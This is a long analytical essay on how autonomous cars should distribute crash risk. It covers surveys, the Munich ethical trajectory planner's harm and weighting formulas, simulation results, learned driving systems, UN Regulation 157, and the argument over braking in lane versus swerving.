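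The studies don't show what the rate is, because the group's risk was always at least a fifth of the single worker's. Expected deaths were therefore at least as high for the five as for the one. A participant who wanted to minimise expected deaths could have given the same answers as one who would protect the larger group even if its risk were tiny. A version with a 0.1% risk for the five would distinguish them, since expected deaths would then be half as high for the group as for the single worker.

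Krügel reports a later experiment, also with Matthias Uhl, that let people divide a risk instead of choosing between two options. A representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people were in the other vehicles, whether one of the road users was a cyclist, and whether the participant was asked to imagine sitting in the self-driving car.

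On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, and they moved it further when the difference in occupants was larger. They accepted a somewhat higher overall chance of a collision to make a severe one less likely. They did this even when they imagined themselves as passengers, whose own risk was lowest in the middle. In a follow-up, nearly all participants correctly identified the middle as the safest position, so few can have moved away from it by mistake. The finding is surprising because in earlier studies, where the outcomes were certain, people preferred to buy a car that put its occupants first. However, a slightly higher risk is much easier to accept than death, and participants only had to imagine the risk.

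*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the work to eight countries and almost 11,000 participants. The large majority in every country weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability, and the results hardly differed between countries. The reluctance to accept risk as a passenger disappeared in all of them. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the world could agree more easily on how cars should distribute everyday risk than on whom they should hit in a crash. The contrast with the cultural differences in the Moral Machine gives their conclusion some support.

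Agreeing that a car should weigh both probability and severity doesn't settle how much weight each should get. In the German experiment, participants saw the chances of a collision as red bars of different lengths and learned only that the overall chance was very small. Their answers therefore show which way they would move the car, but only very roughly how they would trade probability against severity. Every collision was also fatal to everyone involved, so severity meant only the number of people killed, and a real car often cannot count the people in the next vehicle. Somebody will have to choose the weights that the surveys leave open. Krügel, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, calls it a technocratic fallacy to infer that the engineers who calculate the risks should make that choice, because being able to work out how large a risk is doesn't qualify anyone to decide who should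 bear it.

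## How do risk-based planners weigh everyone's risk?

Surveys leave the weights open, but some engineers have already built planners with a place for them. The best known comes from the Technical University of Munich, which released the code. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, believe it is the first to follow the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group. It has no special program for dilemmas, and uses the same procedure to pass a cyclist on a quiet road as to choose between two collisions. The preprint by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) divides the procedure into four steps:

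1. Generate many possible trajectories and estimate the risk that each one poses to every road user, including the car's occupants.
2. Sort the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. Take the highest level that contains any trajectories and score them with a cost function.
4. Follow the trajectory with the lowest score for one time step, then start again.

### How the planner estimates harm

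Risk is again the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread around it, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For a collision between A and B, the change for A is:

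Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction assigns most of the change to the lighter of the two. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. A second formula converts this into harm:

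H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for a gentle contact to near 1 for a violent one, and c_area adjusts for the point of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. H is therefore roughly the probability of a serious or worse injury. The researchers chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the formula treats a fatal injury the same as a serious but survivable one.

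The formula uses only what a car can estimate, such as speed, rough mass and type of road user, and it leaves out age and sex, as German and EU law require. It also leaves out damage to property and harm to animals, so hitting a dog adds to the harm term only if it would injure someone in the car. The resulting behaviour is much the same as under strict priority in the example of the cat, but here it comes from leaving animals out of the formula rather than ranking them below people. The car may still avoid the dog if the software treats it as an obstacle, because the planner favours trajectories without a collision.

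For each road user, the planner calculates p × H at every moment of a trajectory and uses the highest value as that road user's risk. It can't treat the moments as independent chances of a collision, because a car on course to hit a cyclist in 2 seconds is usually still on course a tenth of a second later. A drawback of using only the highest value is that driving close beside a cyclist for five seconds may count as no riskier than doing so for half a second.

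### Sorting before scoring

The lowest of the four levels contains trajectories that the car physically can't follow. The second contains those that lead to a collision, the third those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest those that are valid. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time its passengers lose.

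If no trajectory is valid, the planner drops to the next level and scores trajectories on risk alone, ignoring comfort and journey time until a valid trajectory is available again. Planners with hard constraints can fail to find a solution in this situation.

The maximum acceptable risk can't be zero, or the car would never move, a failure roboticists call the "freezing robot problem". Geisslinger and colleagues argue that speed limits and rules on following distance already imply some maximum for human drivers, but they leave the figure for autonomous vehicles to public debate. Any maximum applies to one manoeuvre at a time, so it is open to Huemer's objection that many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

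### Four principles in one formula

Within a level, the planner combines four principles into a single risk score:

J(risk) = w(B) J(B) + w(E) J(E) + w(M) J(M) − w(B) J(R)

Each w is a weight, and each J measures how badly a trajectory does on one principle.

- **Total risk:** J(B) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the average risk across all n road users. For a given group of people, the trajectory with the lowest average also has the lowest total.
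- **Equality:** J(E) = the sum of |R(i) − R(j)| over all pairs, divided by the number of pairs. This is the average gap between two people's risks.
- **Worst case:** J(M) = (highest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1. This is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power.
- **Responsibility:** J(R) = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is at least 0 and less than 1. This is a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger.

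The discount can apply to someone who breaks a traffic rule, brings a heavy vehicle onto the road, or had room to avoid the collision, like a driver approaching from behind. The planner detects rule-breaking by calculating the area that each road user could legally reach. A pedestrian hit outside that area counts as responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this will deter people from running in front of cars that they expect to stop. But they admit that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker, and that it would also discount the risk to a child who chases a ball into the road. They leave the size of the discount to future research.

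The formula for responsibility also seems to contain a slip. To remove, say, 30% of a person's risk from the average, the planner has to divide the discount by n, as it does for total risk, but the preprint omits this division. In a scene with four road users and any r above a quarter, the formula as written would make the combined total-risk and responsibility terms improve as the responsible person's danger *increased*. The accompanying text shows that this is not intended.

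### Three pedestrians or one

The emergency with three pedestrians in the lane and one to the side shows how the principles pull apart. Take the probability of death on impact as the harm, set γ to 1, and leave out the occupants and responsibility. The scores are then:

| Term | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Equality | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Worst case | 0.200 | 0.500 |
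| Sum with equal weights | 0.350 | 0.725 |

Total risk alone favours swerving, but with equal weights the car brakes. Swerving is better by 0.015 on total risk but worse by 0.09 on equality and 0.30 on the worst case, so the car swerves only if w(B) is greater than 6w(E) + 20w(M). Even if a designer ignored the worst case, total risk would need more than about 86% of the weight for the car to swerve. If the planner also considered responsibility and the three had stepped out illegally, discounting their risk by more than a sixth would make even total risk favour braking, and the car would hit them to spare the person who obeyed the law.

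People who face no risk can change which manoeuvre the equality term favours. If ten more people stand on the pavement, where neither manoeuvre endangers them, the equality scores become 0.0435 for braking and 0.0429 for swerving, so the term now slightly favours swerving. Because most pairs now include someone at zero risk, the term mainly reflects the total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of pairs to make the scale independent of how many people are present, but this does not prevent the effect.

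The exponent γ may matter more than any of the weights. In ordinary driving, the chance of a collision might be 1 in 10,000. If the harm would be 0.5, the risk is 0.00005. With γ at 1, the worst-case term is 0.5, which is 10,000 times larger and would dominate the score given any substantial weight. An exponent of about 14 reduces the term to the size of the risk, but it also shrinks a harm of 0.2 to less than a billionth, so the term then protects people only against the most violent collisions. Two manufacturers could both report giving the worst case a third of the weight, yet have cars that behave very differently because they use different exponents.

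### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic scenes. They weighted the principles equally and compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. IEAI's *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the university's ethics institute, summarises the published paper and likewise reports that vulnerable road users face higher risks under the selfish planner.

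Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), reports the harm from the simulated collisions. He used weights from a survey instead of equal weights, and also tested total risk, equality and the worst case each on its own. The table shows the total harm over all 2,000 scenarios. The column for people in other vehicles is his total for everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

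| Planner | The car's occupants | People in other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst case only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (all three) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard (ignores risk) | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

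The ethical planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56% compared with the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the autonomous vehicle. But most of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles, whose harm rose by 1.07, compared with 0.51 for the autonomous vehicle's occupants. The shift may still be fair, because people in other vehicles also have a vehicle body around them.

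Minimising total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the full combination did, and performed slightly better overall. Equality alone protected them best but caused much more harm to the car's occupants. The planner that considered only the worst case harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did, likely because it ignores probability. It therefore doesn't favour a manoeuvre that makes a collision less likely unless the manoeuvre rules the collision out or makes it less severe.

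These totals come from a small number of accidents, and differences as small as 1.50 against 1.58 may be due to chance. The scenes are also much harder than normal traffic. In a 2023 competition based on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36% in one phase and 50% in the other. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react, so if the autonomous vehicle slows down, a car behind may hit it where a real driver would have stopped. Since only the autonomous vehicle could act to avoid a collision, neither evaluation tested responsibility. When the planner appeared in 2023, the university (TUM, 2023) announced road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR.

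### Objections to the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, Kirchmair and Paulo argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The first complaint may well apply to the worst-case term. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term to John Rawls, who argued that a just society arranges its basic institutions to benefit its worst-off members. Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over a whole life, whereas the planner identifies whoever could suffer the most violent impact in the next few seconds. He also denied that choosing the option with the best worst outcome is a good general rule for decisions under uncertainty, and the harm the worst-case planner caused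 in simulation supports his view.

The second complaint is true of the three pedestrians, but what it describes isn't obviously a fault. Moral principles often conflict, and a weighted sum at least shows how the planner settles the conflict. It becomes a fault if nobody can justify the weights. Geisslinger also found that the scores for total risk, equality and the car's own risk usually rise and fall together across trajectories. A trajectory that keeps clear of everybody does well on all three, so the conflicts probably matter in only a minority of situations.

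Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the autonomous vehicle's point of view. If the car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, it rates the manoeuvre as safe because it has tracked that vehicle throughout, but the other driver has not seen it coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore makes two estimates for every possible collision, one based on the car's uncertainty about the other road user and one based on that road user's likely uncertainty about the car.

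They claim that the Munich planner also ignores differences in severity. This seems mistaken, since the planner's harm formula gives the pedestrian in the earlier example a change of speed 20 times the car's. Their point about uncertainty is sounder. In one of their simulated merges, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not.

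Tolksdorf and colleagues tried an altruistic planner that considered only the risk to others, along with the selfish planner and the balanced one, which counted both sides of each possible collision equally. The altruistic planner produced the highest combined risk of the three because it exposed the car to much more danger without making other people consistently much safer than the balanced planner did. This is a reason not to make cars purely self-sacrificing, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right, since there are many settings between equal and altruistic. The researchers also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are at an early stage.

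### Drivers that learn from data

Both of these planners need explicit trajectories to score. A learned driver may supply them, as Waymo's does, and the formulas can then reject or rank the trajectories the network proposes. A network that goes straight from images to steering produces no trajectories to score, so engineers have to teach it the principle in training.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained driving software by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Their simulated car practised in 1,300 scenes that Waymo had recorded in American cities. It earned rewards for keeping up its speed and making progress, and 25 points for arriving. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also lost 15 points for leaving the road, the same penalty as for hitting a pedestrian.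 Figures like these set how much one outcome counts against another, even if the programmer chose them only to make the training work.

The ethical part was a separate cost, calculated with the Munich planner's harm model and its terms for total risk, equality and the worst case. Li and Okhrin set a limit on how much of this cost the car could accumulate. The training then maximised:

reward − λ × (accumulated cost − limit)

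The training process adjusts λ, the penalty rate. While the car exceeds the limit, λ rises, which makes safer driving more worthwhile. Once the car is within the limit, λ can fall. The designers choose the limit instead of λ, and training finds a value of λ that meets it.

On 75 new scenes, the driver trained with the strictest limit posed an average risk to others of 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a driver trained without the ethical cost. A driver trained with the same cost subtracted from its reward as an ordinary penalty, with no limit, posed a risk of 0.158, barely better than the 0.164 of a selfish driver trained in the same way. The choice between a limit and a penalty can therefore matter as much as the choice of principle.

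Another obstacle was that dangerous moments were so rare in the recordings that the cost was nearly always close to zero, which left the car little to learn from. Li and Okhrin trained the car more often on the experiences it could learn most from, including the risky ones. Without this, it did not learn to stay within the limit.

They conclude that protecting others also makes the car itself safer. The ethical driver faced less risk than the selfish one under the two stricter limits (0.029 against 0.041 under the strictest), but slightly more under the loosest. The results also vary so much between scenes that testing 75 scenes gives only a rough comparison.

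Even when such a limit works, it is weaker than a hard constraint because it applies to the average risk over many drives. A car can satisfy it and still take an unacceptable risk on a single drive. The simulation also gave the car accurate positions for everyone nearby, which real sensors do not.

Waymo has said that it also uses rewards and penalties in training. To judge how its cars divide risk, outsiders would need to know the size of each penalty, how the training measures harm, and any limit it imposes.

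### Supervising a planner with human reasons

A different approach leaves the planner as it is and monitors its choices. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues return to the car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Their software continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of three people. The policymaker's score falls if the car crosses the centre line, the cyclist's falls if the car stays too close, and the driver's falls after ten seconds of waiting. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner has to look for a new trajectory, and it may then relax the rule against using the opposite lane. A companion paper, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), also counts people the car affects only indirectly, including society at large.

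In simulation, the ordinary planner followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With supervision, the car crossed the line after about 11 seconds, overtook, and arrived in 18. Because the supervisor only needs data on what the car is doing, engineers could also attach it to a learned driving system. The scores would record why the car changed its plan.

The scores in this method contain implicit weights. With the settings in the experiment, each metre over the centre line reduces the policymaker's score by the same proportion as each extra second of waiting reduces the driver's. The car can be almost 1.8 metres over the line before the policymaker's score falls below 0.7. The trigger detects that someone has a reason to object, but Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't resolve conflicts between values, so the planner still has to decide whose objection should prevail.

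### Who should set the weights?

If nobody else provides the weights, a company's engineers will choose them, perhaps without seeing this as a moral choice. Geisslinger and colleagues want a "social consensus" among all road users. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair agree that, whether we like it or not, "we the people have to decide" (quoted in Hölzer).

In Geisslinger's Ethical Vehicle Experiment, 247 people answered nine questions, and he used their answers to calculate how much weight each person gave to the three principles. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst case and 11.7% for equality. A combination of the three could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The principles therefore seem to capture much of what people care about.

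But people disagreed widely about the weights. Their weights for the worst case ranged over about 85 percentage points, and no single combination was particularly common. The average is a compromise that few participants may have wanted, and a small change in it can change what the car does. With these weights and an exponent of 14, the car facing the four pedestrians brakes by a narrow margin, 0.055 against 0.058. If the average weight for equality had been 8% instead of 11.7%, with the difference going to the worst case, the car would swerve.

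Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might use different settings, and they call user choice an important requirement. Letting passengers choose would respect their values, but a cyclist beside the car would have no say in a setting that affects her safety at least as much. User choice is much easier to defend for comfort settings than for settings that divide risk between strangers.

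Public agreement on these three weights would also leave unsettled how heavily risk counts against speed, which matters more. The complete score in Geisslinger's simulations adds the risk score to penalties for leaving the planned path and for missing the target speed. The relative weights of these parts determine how much danger the car accepts to save time. Geisslinger set them by experiment while building a basic planner, and the survey did not cover them. A public vote on equality and the worst case would change little if a manufacturer could then cut the weight of all risk against speed to a tenth.

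Regulators would therefore do better to control results than weights, because a weight's meaning depends on the rest of the formula. They could require every manufacturer to run the same scenarios and publish the resulting harm to its passengers, people in other vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists. A cyclists' association could then object to a car that protected its passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk, without knowing what γ was. This would also work for a learned driving system that has no explicit weights. The regulator would have to keep some scenarios secret, or manufacturers could tune their cars to the test.

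## Should the car simply brake in its lane?

Agreeing on weights in public would be slow and contentious, but one policy seems to need hardly any weights. In an emergency, the car brakes as hard as it can and leaves its lane only in exceptional cases. Hölzer argues for this in his review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book, mainly because of what the car can't know. Braking makes a collision less severe whatever the object ahead turns out to be. Swerving endangers people who were not involved before, some of whom the car may not have detected, and nobody can predict how they will react. If the car leaves the road, it may also lose grip, roll over or hit something solid. Hölzer wants cars to brake until they can reliably estimate the added risk of swerving, and even then he would allow a swerve only if that risk is acceptable.

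He also argues that swerving would be unfair, because most such emergencies would probably begin with somebody breaking a traffic rule, and swerving would move the danger to people who had obeyed the law. This argument is weaker, because an emergency can also begin with a fallen tree, or with a child who runs after a ball and is hardly to blame. Hölzer adds that Paulo and Kirchmair's own recommendations favor braking, since they call risk reduction their overarching principle. But their recommendations also include saving the greatest number, so they don't settle what to do when swerving would save more people.

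Hölzer discloses that he works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate. His argument may be right, but manufacturers also have their own reason to like a braking default, because a car that did what driving instructors recommend is easier to defend in court.

### What UN Regulation 157 allows

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already treats leaving the lane in an emergency as an exception. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. A human driver must be available to take over.

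Under the version that took effect on 4 January 2023, a collision risk is "imminent" once braking at less than 5 metres per second per second (m/s²) can no longer prevent the collision. The car must then make an emergency manoeuvre, which may involve full braking, steering or both. It can steer freely within its lane, but paragraph 5.3.5 restricts crossing a lane marking. Hölzer accurately summarises three of the paragraph's conditions.

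| Condition for crossing the line | What the software must verify |
|---|---|
| It is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking | The probability and severity of every likely collision, for both manoeuvres |
| It causes no collision with a vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path | That nobody's predicted movements cross the new path |
| It forces no vehicle in the other lane to slow down "unmanageably" | The speed and distance of traffic approaching from behind, and how hard it would have to brake |

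The car must also have enough information about what is in front, beside and behind it to judge the danger of crossing. It should aim not to cross if the hazard was within sensor range before a collision became imminent, since it could then have braked earlier.

Engineers still have to interpret these conditions. "At least as safe" could mean that the total risk must not rise, or that neither the occupants nor anyone else may be worse off. A swerve that cut the occupants' risk by 10 percentage points and raised a motorcyclist's by 1 would pass on the first reading and fail on the second. The ban on causing a collision needs a threshold, because every swerve carries some chance of one. The regulation gives no figure for "unmanageably" either, although its rules for a lane change at the end of a failed handover to the driver use a deceleration limit of 3.7 m/s². Suppose a car in the next lane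 is approaching 40 km/h faster than the swerving car, and its driver takes 1.4 seconds to react. To slow to the swerving car's speed within that limit, the driver needs to be about 32 metres back. If engineers treated 6 m/s² as manageable, 26 metres would be enough.

A braking default therefore still needs trade-off rates, unless the car must *always* brake. Once a manufacturer allows exceptions, the planner has to compare the risks of braking and swerving, and somebody has to decide how to weigh them.

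Hölzer wants to apply the default well beyond these lane-keeping systems. He answers the objection that the systems rely on a human driver by pointing out that a request to take over is useless moments before a crash. But the roads also differ, since on a motorway the software mostly has to check for vehicles in marked lanes, while in a city the space beside the lane may be a pavement full of people.

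### The case from vehicle dynamics

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, defends something closer to an absolute rule. She concludes that if a well-maintained car will hit something whether it swerves or brakes in a straight line, and neither object is a vehicle on the road, it should always brake in a straight line. She quotes Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, who said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

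As in the example of the three pedestrians, steering uses grip that the car could have used for braking, so a car that swerves hits at a higher speed than one that only brakes. In research that Davnall cites, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h.

A swerving car is also more likely to skid. A tyre usually grips the road better when it rolls than when it slides, so if braking and steering together demand more grip than the tyre has, it starts to slide and loses some of the grip it had. The car may then spin and expose its side, which protects the occupants less than the front does. Davnall cites figures that put the driver's risk of death at 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact when the collision changes the car's speed by 30 mph.

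Swerving might still be justified, despite these drawbacks, if it spared many more people. Davnall replies that the car will seldom know this, partly because it can't reliably count the people in a group. If schoolchildren run into the road, some may jump back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it. Even an empty grass verge may hide a ditch. She thinks that collecting enough data on pedestrians to tell who is most at risk would mean monitoring everybody all the time.

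Davnall's claim that the car should always brake in its lane depends mainly on the argument about information. Vehicle dynamics make swerving worse but don't rule it out. In the example of the three pedestrians, the swerving car hit at a higher speed and still caused fewer expected deaths. The claim therefore requires that the car never have good enough information about what is beside it, which may become less true as sensors improve.

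### When steering works better than braking

A car's stopping distance rises with the square of its speed, while the distance it needs to move aside rises only in proportion to its speed. Suppose a car on a dry road can brake at 8 m/s² or steer to accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and has to move 2 metres sideways to clear a narrow obstacle.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 metres aside |
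|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 12 m |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 20 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 25 m |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 32 m |

The table leaves out the time steering takes to build up, so it slightly overstates the benefit of swerving. Even so, it shows no benefit at 50 km/h. In city traffic, where the car is slow and people may be standing beside the lane, braking will usually also save the most lives. But at 100 km/h, the car can steer around an obstacle 25 to 48 metres ahead when it is too close to stop.

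At motorway speeds, a car can swerve gently around an obstacle that it would hit at over 50 mph even after full braking. This contradicts Davnall's claim that any swerve sharp enough to avoid such a collision is absurdly risky. At 130 km/h, a car that brakes fully for an obstacle 50 metres ahead hits it at about 81 km/h, just over 50 mph. Moving 2 metres aside in that distance takes only about a quarter of the available grip, and straightening up takes about the same amount. If the sensors show that the next lane is empty, a car that could only brake might kill its passengers for no benefit to anyone. Regulation 157 permits the swerve. It arguably also requires a car with the right equipment to make it, because under another paragraph the car must avoid any collision it can "safely" avoid without causing another.

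Braking is also less effective when the danger comes from another vehicle's motion. Davnall discusses a case from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, in which a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Stopping would do little for the passengers, since the truck would still hit them. Davnall accepts that her solution does not cover this case, but thinks braking is at least a good start, because a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck driver gets more time to correct.

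*Looking for an out*, a study published by Waymo, tested how people in a driving simulator responded when an oncoming vehicle unexpectedly moved into their path. What the drivers did, and whether they crashed, depended strongly on how uncertain the other vehicle's path was. This supports Hölzer's emphasis on uncertainty, but an autonomous vehicle might predict the path better or worse than the human drivers did.

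Public accounts of emergencies involving driverless cars are a poor guide to how often the cars swerve. Waymo's cars braked for the child in Santa Monica and slowed for the raccoon in Texas, but two incidents can't establish a pattern. In a fatal collision in 2018, the problem was late braking. According to Lab Manager, Uber's test car could have stopped within three seconds but did no emergency braking before the last 1.3 seconds. German law requires keepers to store data on unplanned swerves, which would be much better evidence if the authorities published them.

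Regulation 157 conflicts most sharply with saving more lives when the next lane is occupied. Suppose a coach carrying 40 people stops suddenly on a motorway, and a car with one occupant is alongside the autonomous vehicle. Swerving into the car might be expected to kill fewer people than hitting the coach. The regulation still forbids it, because its ban on causing another collision applies however many people are in the coach.

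### What people expect the car to do

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments, with 1,638 participants in total, to test whether people share the preference for braking. In the first, an autonomous vehicle had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either choice could lead to a collision with another road user. Some participants learned how likely each collision was, while others learned that the likelihood was unknown.

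Participants who knew the probabilities changed their judgements considerably as those probabilities changed, while the judgements of those who didn't know them varied less. The researchers conclude that people regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when swerving would lead to somewhat less expected harm.

In the second experiment, participants judged the car's decision after it had hit somebody. Knowing the bad outcome affected their view of swerving more than their view of staying in the lane. This matters to manufacturers because juries and journalists also judge a crash after they know who died. *Looking for an out* also warns about hindsight in judging evasive manoeuvres. A swerve that was the best choice given the information available can look reckless once it has killed a bystander.

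People's judgment of the default changes little in hindsight, which is an advantage, but that doesn't make the default right. People may find it easier to excuse a death when the car didn't turn towards the victim.

The preference for braking also weakens as more lives are at stake. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, respondents weighed a car's occupant against pedestrians. They found swerving significantly more acceptable with four lives at risk against one than with one against one. For self-driving cars, acceptance was already higher at two against one. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people were more willing to save pedestrians when the pedestrians' risk of injury was greater.

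The AA's *Life or death decisions for autonomous vehicles* reports a poll about a car with one passenger that is going too fast to stop for two children. Only 5% chose to carry straight on, while 54% would have the car swerve into the back of a parked lorry and 40% preferred not to say. The wording probably explains part of this result, because "carry straight on, running over the children" is a very different option from an emergency stop, even if the car would hit the children either way. The poll is compatible with Meder and colleagues' experiments if people want the car to brake when they are unsure what will happen, and to swerve when they are told that staying in the lane will kill children.

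### Who bears the cost of a braking default

If the car brakes in its lane by default, whoever is in that lane bears most of the remaining risk. This may be a pedestrian on a crossing, a road worker or a family in a broken-down car, and some of these people have no choice about being there. People on the pavement gain the most, because they can rely on the car not turning towards them.

The benefits and risks of the default only partly even out. Its defenders can say that nearly everyone is sometimes on the pavement and sometimes in the road, but someone who has to cross a fast road twice a day to reach a bus stop bears more of the risk than someone who travels by car. Still, the default applies regardless of who would be hit, which is probably why Paulo and colleagues' participants accepted staying on course more readily than any other impartial rule.

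Adopting the default is also a moral decision. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair describe refraining from evasive action as a conscious decision to let "fate" take its course. Human drivers can plead that they had no time to think, but Davnall notes that a car's designers cannot. If designers choose a braking policy knowing that it will kill more people than an alternative, they have accepted the extra deaths in return for something else, such as predictability or protection for bystanders.

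But they may not know this, and a policy only has to do better across all the emergencies in which the car would apply it. In the example of the three pedestrians, always braking causes 600 more deaths per 10,000 emergencies than always swerving when the chance of hitting them is 0.6, and 300 fewer when it is 0.45. If the software can't tell the two kinds of emergency apart, braking saves more lives overall as long as more than two-thirds of them are of the 0.45 kind. A designer who cares only about the number of deaths could therefore have good reason to adopt the default, and to drop it once better sensors could distinguish the two.

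Braking also leaves most ethical questions about driving unresolved. Krügel argues that a simple heuristic such as "hitting the brakes" can't determine how a car should distribute risk in everyday traffic.

### Do rare dilemmas matter for design?

Some critics think this debate concerns situations too rare or artificial to guide engineers. Suryana and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, consider routine conflicts more important. For example, when a car approaches a pedestrian crossing with a poor view, slowing down more makes pedestrians safer but delays traffic. This trade-off arises constantly and is difficult even when nobody dies.

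*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* uses dilemmas but acknowledges that they largely exaggerate the decisions cars will face. It recommends studying more practical questions, such as how assertively a car should drive in heavy traffic or whether it may speed when a passenger is seriously ill.

Paulo and Kirchmair defend thought experiments as a "laboratory of the mind", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher James Robert Brown. Just as a chemist purifies a substance to study it, a philosopher removes uncertainty to find out whether, for instance, the number of people harmed matters. The philosopher Geoff Keeling also defends dilemmas as a way to find which values can conflict in an accident. Hölzer accepts that this works within moral theory, but objects that Paulo and Kirchmair's book also gives policymakers practical advice. Paulo and Kirchmair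 set probabilities aside when defending the trolley cases, then tell regulators that "probabilities matter".

His objection is a fair reason not to derive a rule directly from a thought experiment, but it doesn't rule out using thought experiments. The coach example is artificial, yet it shows that Regulation 157 gives a bystander complete protection regardless of the numbers involved, which someone reading the text quickly might miss. Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues also defend dilemmas as illustrations of conflicts that appear in the statistics of a whole fleet. Even if no single car ever faces a dilemma, a change in software might reduce the total number of injuries but leave pedestrians with a larger share of them.

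Even if true dilemmas are rare, a manufacturer still has to decide how its cars should respond, because the cars will do something when one occurs. If one occurred in every 10 million rides, Waymo's cars would face about two a year in California alone, based on the company's September ride total there.

The rarity of these emergencies does, however, strengthen the case for braking. Software that can swerve in a real emergency can also swerve by mistake, for a shadow or a plastic bag. In the example of the three pedestrians, swerving prevents 0.06 expected deaths per emergency. If each mistaken swerve caused 0.001 expected deaths, 60 of them for every real emergency would cancel the benefit. Mistaken emergency stops are also dangerous, mainly to people in the vehicles behind, but those drivers are supposed to leave room for a sudden stop, while people on a pavement don't leave room for a car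 to swerve.
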